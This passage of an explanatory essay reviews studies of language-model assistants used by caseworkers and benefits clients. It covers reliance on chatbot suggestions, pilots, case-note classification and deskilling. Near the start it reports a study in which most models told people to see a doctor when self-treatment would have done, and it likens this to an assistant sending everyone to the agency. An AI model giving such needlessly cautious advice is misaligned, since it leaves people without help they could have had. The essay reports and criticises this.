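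Other recent results are less encouraging. In *MentalHospital* (2026), 12 models and 22 clinicians and trainees interviewed simulated psychiatric patients. The best models scored higher than the experts for expressing empathy (2.16 against 1.22) but lower for professional interviewing (3.72 against 4.25), which includes gathering information efficiently. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* describes a study in which most models told people to see a doctor even when self-treatment would have been enough. The researcher Marvin Kopka concluded that newer models are not necessarily better at answering patients' questions. A benefits assistant that told everyone to call the agency would also be safe for its developer, but it would be little help to someone who has already spent an hour on hold.

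These later tests score the models but don't measure what members of the public take away from a conversation, so they can't show whether the gap Bean and colleagues found has closed.

Bean and colleagues also repeated their experiment with a language model playing each user. The simulated users named a relevant condition 61 per cent of the time, far more often than the real ones. They struggled with different scenarios than real people did, and in most scenarios they all chose the same action, while real people's choices varied. Current models may imitate people better. But until somebody runs the same comparison for benefits, a high score with simulated clients is a poor reason to release an assistant to everyone, though it is a reason to try it with a few hundred real clients.

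### Caseworkers and a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

Caseworkers should be better able than clients to use a model's answers, because they know the programme and can spot mistakes. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles, who had four years' experience on average. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP. The questions were hard because the researchers based them on mistakes that government offices often make. Two experts confirmed each answer.

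The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work alone and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. Language models had written the suggestions beforehand, and the researchers chose the most helpful correct one and the most plausible wrong one for each question. This let them control how often each caseworker's chatbot was right.

| Share of suggestions that were correct | Caseworkers' average score |
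|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53 to 73% | 57% |
| 80 to 93% | 73% |
| 96 to 100% | 76% |

With the best suggestions, caseworkers scored 27 percentage points higher than they did alone. On the hardest questions, a correct suggestion raised the share they got right from 22 to 68 per cent.

Wrong suggestions from the chatbot made caseworkers much less accurate. On the questions for which the researchers had a wrong suggestion to show, caseworkers working alone got 38 per cent right, and seeing the suggestion roughly halved that score. The drop was largest on easy questions, where caseworkers working alone got at least three-quarters right and a wrong suggestion cut their score by about two-thirds. Caseworkers who knew the answer, or would have worked it out, gave it up because the chatbot suggested a different one.

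Caseworkers also ignored many of the chatbot's correct suggestions. Their scores rose with the chatbot's accuracy until it was about 80 per cent accurate, then levelled off. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". Even when every suggestion was correct, caseworkers got only 65 per cent of the hard questions right.

Both problems probably arose because caseworkers couldn't tell how good their chatbot was. Their estimates of its accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). They said they followed about 70 per cent of its suggestions, and how often they agreed with it did not noticeably depend on its quality. Years of experience made little difference to their scores.

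The experiment probably exaggerates both the help and the harm to expect from an ordinary chatbot. The researchers picked the most helpful correct suggestions, and participants did not have to work out what to ask. Nava's own chatbot got 85 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right, but only 76 per cent when the researchers removed the options. The researchers also picked the most convincing mistakes, and they left out the links to official sources that Nava's chatbot provides. The unaided score is low partly because they asked caseworkers not to look anything up, which caseworkers could do at work. More than a third of the participants also failed a check of whether they were reading carefully, although caseworkers may be similarly inattentive at work.

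The experiment's main limitation as a test of the skills navigators are proud of is that every question came with the client's facts. A card listed her age, disability status, citizenship, employment and gender. In one question, caseworkers had to decide whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The answer depended on her age and disability status, which were both on the card. The client had also already mentioned her travel costs, whereas the cleaner never mentions her medicines. The experiment tested knowledge of the rules, so a caseworker who scored 76 per cent could still be a poor interviewer.

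### What caseworkers did with the tools at work

Caseworkers in the experiment saw suggestions whether or not they wanted them, but in an office they have to decide to ask. Nava gave its chatbot to 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County for 14 weeks, inside a website they already used to check what clients could claim. Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, report that about 65 per cent of those with access used it, sending an average of 14 questions each, or about one a week. Use fell over time, though a few people became heavy users, mostly at sites where staff took part in training and encouraged each other. Offices that handled clients quickly used it more than those that worked with the same people for months.

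Some caseworkers told Nava that they forgot about the chatbot because they checked benefits only once or twice a month. Others preferred official websites, or wanted to see when an answer was last updated. Some felt they already knew what to tell the client. Their confidence may be the most serious obstacle, since unaided caseworkers in the experiment got half the questions wrong. Caseworkers who are confident in a wrong answer won't ask the chatbot, even though those are the cases where it could help most. One caseworker used it to learn about tax credits for foster youth before running advice sessions.

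Chen and colleagues estimate that the chatbot makes caseworkers 40 per cent more accurate, but this relative gain comes from the experiment with scripted suggestions, not from the pilot. They also say newer staff benefit most, which is hard to reconcile with the weak effect of experience in the experiment. The pilot had too few people to show whether the chatbot made the work easier. The chatbot's answers were written at a 10th to 12th grade reading level, above the recommended 8th, so a caseworker who read one out to a client would often have had to simplify it.

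Nava and Amplifi, the nonprofit behind that website, have also built an assistant that fills in application forms. Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers' service delivery* describes a trial with about a dozen staff at Riverside County's Children and Families Commission. The assistant first lists missing information, so that the client can start looking for a medical record, for example, while still in the room. It then fills in what it can from the organisation's records, marks those fields, explains where the data came from, and leaves the worker to correct and approve the form. The developers hid the assistant's progress display because workers were watching it instead of the client.

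Staff say the tool leaves them more time to talk to people. This is plausible, but it rests on their own accounts, and there are no figures yet on how many applications succeeded. The tool could also lead staff to miss things, because going through a form line by line, though tedious, gives them a chance to ask questions. If the assistant copies the household from last year's record, nobody asks who cooks. The list of missing items may not catch unclaimed medical costs either, because most people can properly leave that line blank. The developers could fix this by having the assistant prompt the worker to confirm certain lines aloud with the client, even when it has already filled them in.

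Nava's *Experimenting with AI-powered tools in public benefits* (2024) describes an early experiment with a referral tool that offered Alcoholics Anonymous and a divorce course to someone who needed support after having a baby, probably because it searched for the word "support". Any navigator would reject those referrals at once, but she is much less likely to catch a wrong answer about medical deductions that reads exactly like a right one. As models improve, more of their remaining mistakes will probably be this hard to spot.

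### What a model missed in case notes

Caseworkers also write many notes about their clients, and an assistant that read them all might notice something a busy worker had missed. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, tried this at a large Canadian child welfare agency. Each family had a plan with agreed steps, such as learning to control anger. The researchers gave a language model 6,031 notes from 100 cases and asked whether each note showed progress on a step. One researcher also read every note and consulted colleagues at the agency about the unclear ones.

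The model agreed with the human reader on 80 per cent of the notes from short cases and 73 per cent of those from the longest. It usually erred by reporting progress that wasn't there. If a step was to "develop a safety plan", it tended to count any mention of safety as progress. It also missed progress when the note used a hospital's initials or mentioned that a patient was on a "Form 1", terms that anyone who worked in mental health there would have understood.

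A better model would fix some of this. For privacy, the researchers used a small version of Llama 3.1 that could run on an ordinary computer, and they removed people's names, which made it hard to tell which parent had done what. Propel's assistant had no trouble with "smrf". An agency that can't send its notes to an outside company may have to use smaller models for some time, but it could help them by providing a list of its own abbreviations.

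Other errors came from the task itself. In one family, the plan was for the parents to see a mediator about custody. They didn't, so the caseworker reluctantly mediated between them herself. It was unclear whether this counted as progress. The agency's own staff thought a manager might say no because mediation was not her job, while caseworkers often do such things to keep a family's trust. In the longest cases, the plan had often stopped making sense. A father can't work on his visits with his child, for example, once he is under house arrest. Caseworkers adapted months before anyone revised the plan, and a model that checked their notes against the plan would have marked them as departing from it.

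A stronger model could well recognise that the plan was out of date if asked. But it would still need to know whether the agency wanted it to judge the notes as a manager or a caseworker would, and the agency had not decided this for its own staff.

### Will workers lose the skill?

Some workers worry that new colleagues who get their questions from a tool will never learn to think of them themselves. For *Empowering Social Service with AI*, Tan, Soh and colleagues (2025) worked with 51 social service staff in a Southeast Asian country. Of these, 24 tried a prototype based on GPT-4 Turbo in 2024, using notes from their own cases. Newer workers liked it because it gave them somewhere to start, and one called it a "readily-available supervisor". The director of one centre wondered whether it would "disable our ability to make assessments".

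Experienced staff noticed when the tool left out the risk of violence in a family conflict, recommended a workshop for a client who didn't want outside help, and suggested a talking therapy for someone who, in his worker's judgement, could not have followed it. Supervisors feared that juniors would miss such mistakes. The tool was therefore safest when used by experienced staff, who needed it least. If it kept juniors from becoming experienced, fewer people would eventually be able to correct it.

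Other staff thought the danger was small. They said most of the work happens face to face, where a worker has to respond at once, so anyone who just followed the tool would soon be found out. That may be true of family counselling, but it is less reassuring for benefits work, where a worker can type while the client talks and nobody finds out if the worker misses a need.

Peng, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services*, heard similar fears from 16 peer specialists and 10 service users in New Jersey. Peer specialists draw on their own experience of mental illness or addiction to support others. Several participants thought that training newcomers mainly to operate a model would stop peers from passing on what they have learned. They also described knowledge that a model would lack. Clients shade the truth about convictions or money,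 and peers learn to notice what they leave out. A model recommends a service one town over when no bus goes there, or eight hours' sleep to someone who doesn't know where she will sleep. When such advice fails, the client blames the peer who passed it on.

These are predictions from people who had spent about an hour with a prototype or had discussed one in a workshop. Neither study measured anyone's skill before and after. Gosciak and colleagues didn't either, since their caseworkers could see the suggestions throughout. To test the effect on skill, an agency could train some new navigators with an assistant and some without, then have both groups interview the same actors unaided six months later. New recruits would be the best group to test because Swedish employment caseworkers seem to make most of their improvement in their first two years.

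An assistant could also help workers learn, because benefits work gives them little feedback on what they miss and a tool could supply some. One supervisor in Tan and colleagues' study planned to bring the tool's list of suggested questions to meetings with a junior colleague and ask which ones she had put to the client and how comfortable she had felt asking them. This would make the junior colleague practise questioning clients, whereas if the list appeared during the interview, she could read it out without understanding why any question was there. Participants in Peng and colleagues' study similarly wanted the worker to hear the client's story first and consult the model between sessions.

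### Dividing the work

These results suggest a division of labour in which the assistant would supply the rules, fill in the forms and track the deadlines, while the worker would listen, earn the client's trust and decide what to ask. A fair amount of evidence supports this. Even the 2025 version of Nava's chatbot answered questions about California's rules much more accurately than caseworkers did from memory. And the people in the medical trial needed someone to draw the facts out of them and tell them which part of the answer mattered, as a good interviewer does.

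But workers use the rules to decide what to ask. The worker at Lakeside asked the widow about a special diet because she knew the cost of one could make her eligible. A caseworker who leaves the medical deduction to the chatbot has no particular reason to mention medicines, so she never asks the chatbot a question it could have answered correctly. An assistant that follows the interview could prompt her, much as the French social workers' software suggested which benefits to discuss. Caseworkers in the experiment ignored many correct suggestions, though, so she would have to be more willing to accept prompts than they were.

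Agencies also tend to justify keeping a caseworker involved by saying that she will catch the assistant's mistakes. In the experiment, caseworkers missed most of the plausible mistakes and often doubted correct answers. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot for the most consequential questions, such as whether someone is eligible. That makes sense only if they have time to look up the rule, because a caseworker who relies on her memory may well be wrong more often than the chatbot. Displaying the relevant sentence of the manual beside each answer seems more promising, although nobody has yet shown that it makes caseworkers more accurate. The better reason to keep caseworkers involved is that they can find out what the client hasn't said.

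An assistant may not give caseworkers more time to talk with clients. Caseworkers took 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without. If using an assistant to fill in forms does save hours, Lipsky would expect demand to absorb them. A county could raise each worker's caseload from 200 to 250, for example, so managers who want longer interviews will have to schedule time for them.

The scheme also assumes that the client has a caseworker. On the evening their money didn't arrive, many of Propel's users presumably had only an assistant or a closed phone line to turn to. Propel's arrangement, in which the assistant handles the conversation and staff take the cases it can't, is more realistic for them. But it leaves the interviewing to the assistant and relies on it to detect when it is failing. If the assistant confidently sends a client to the wrong form, staff won't be alerted. The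 app will still show within weeks whether her next deposit came, and if it didn't, somebody can call her.
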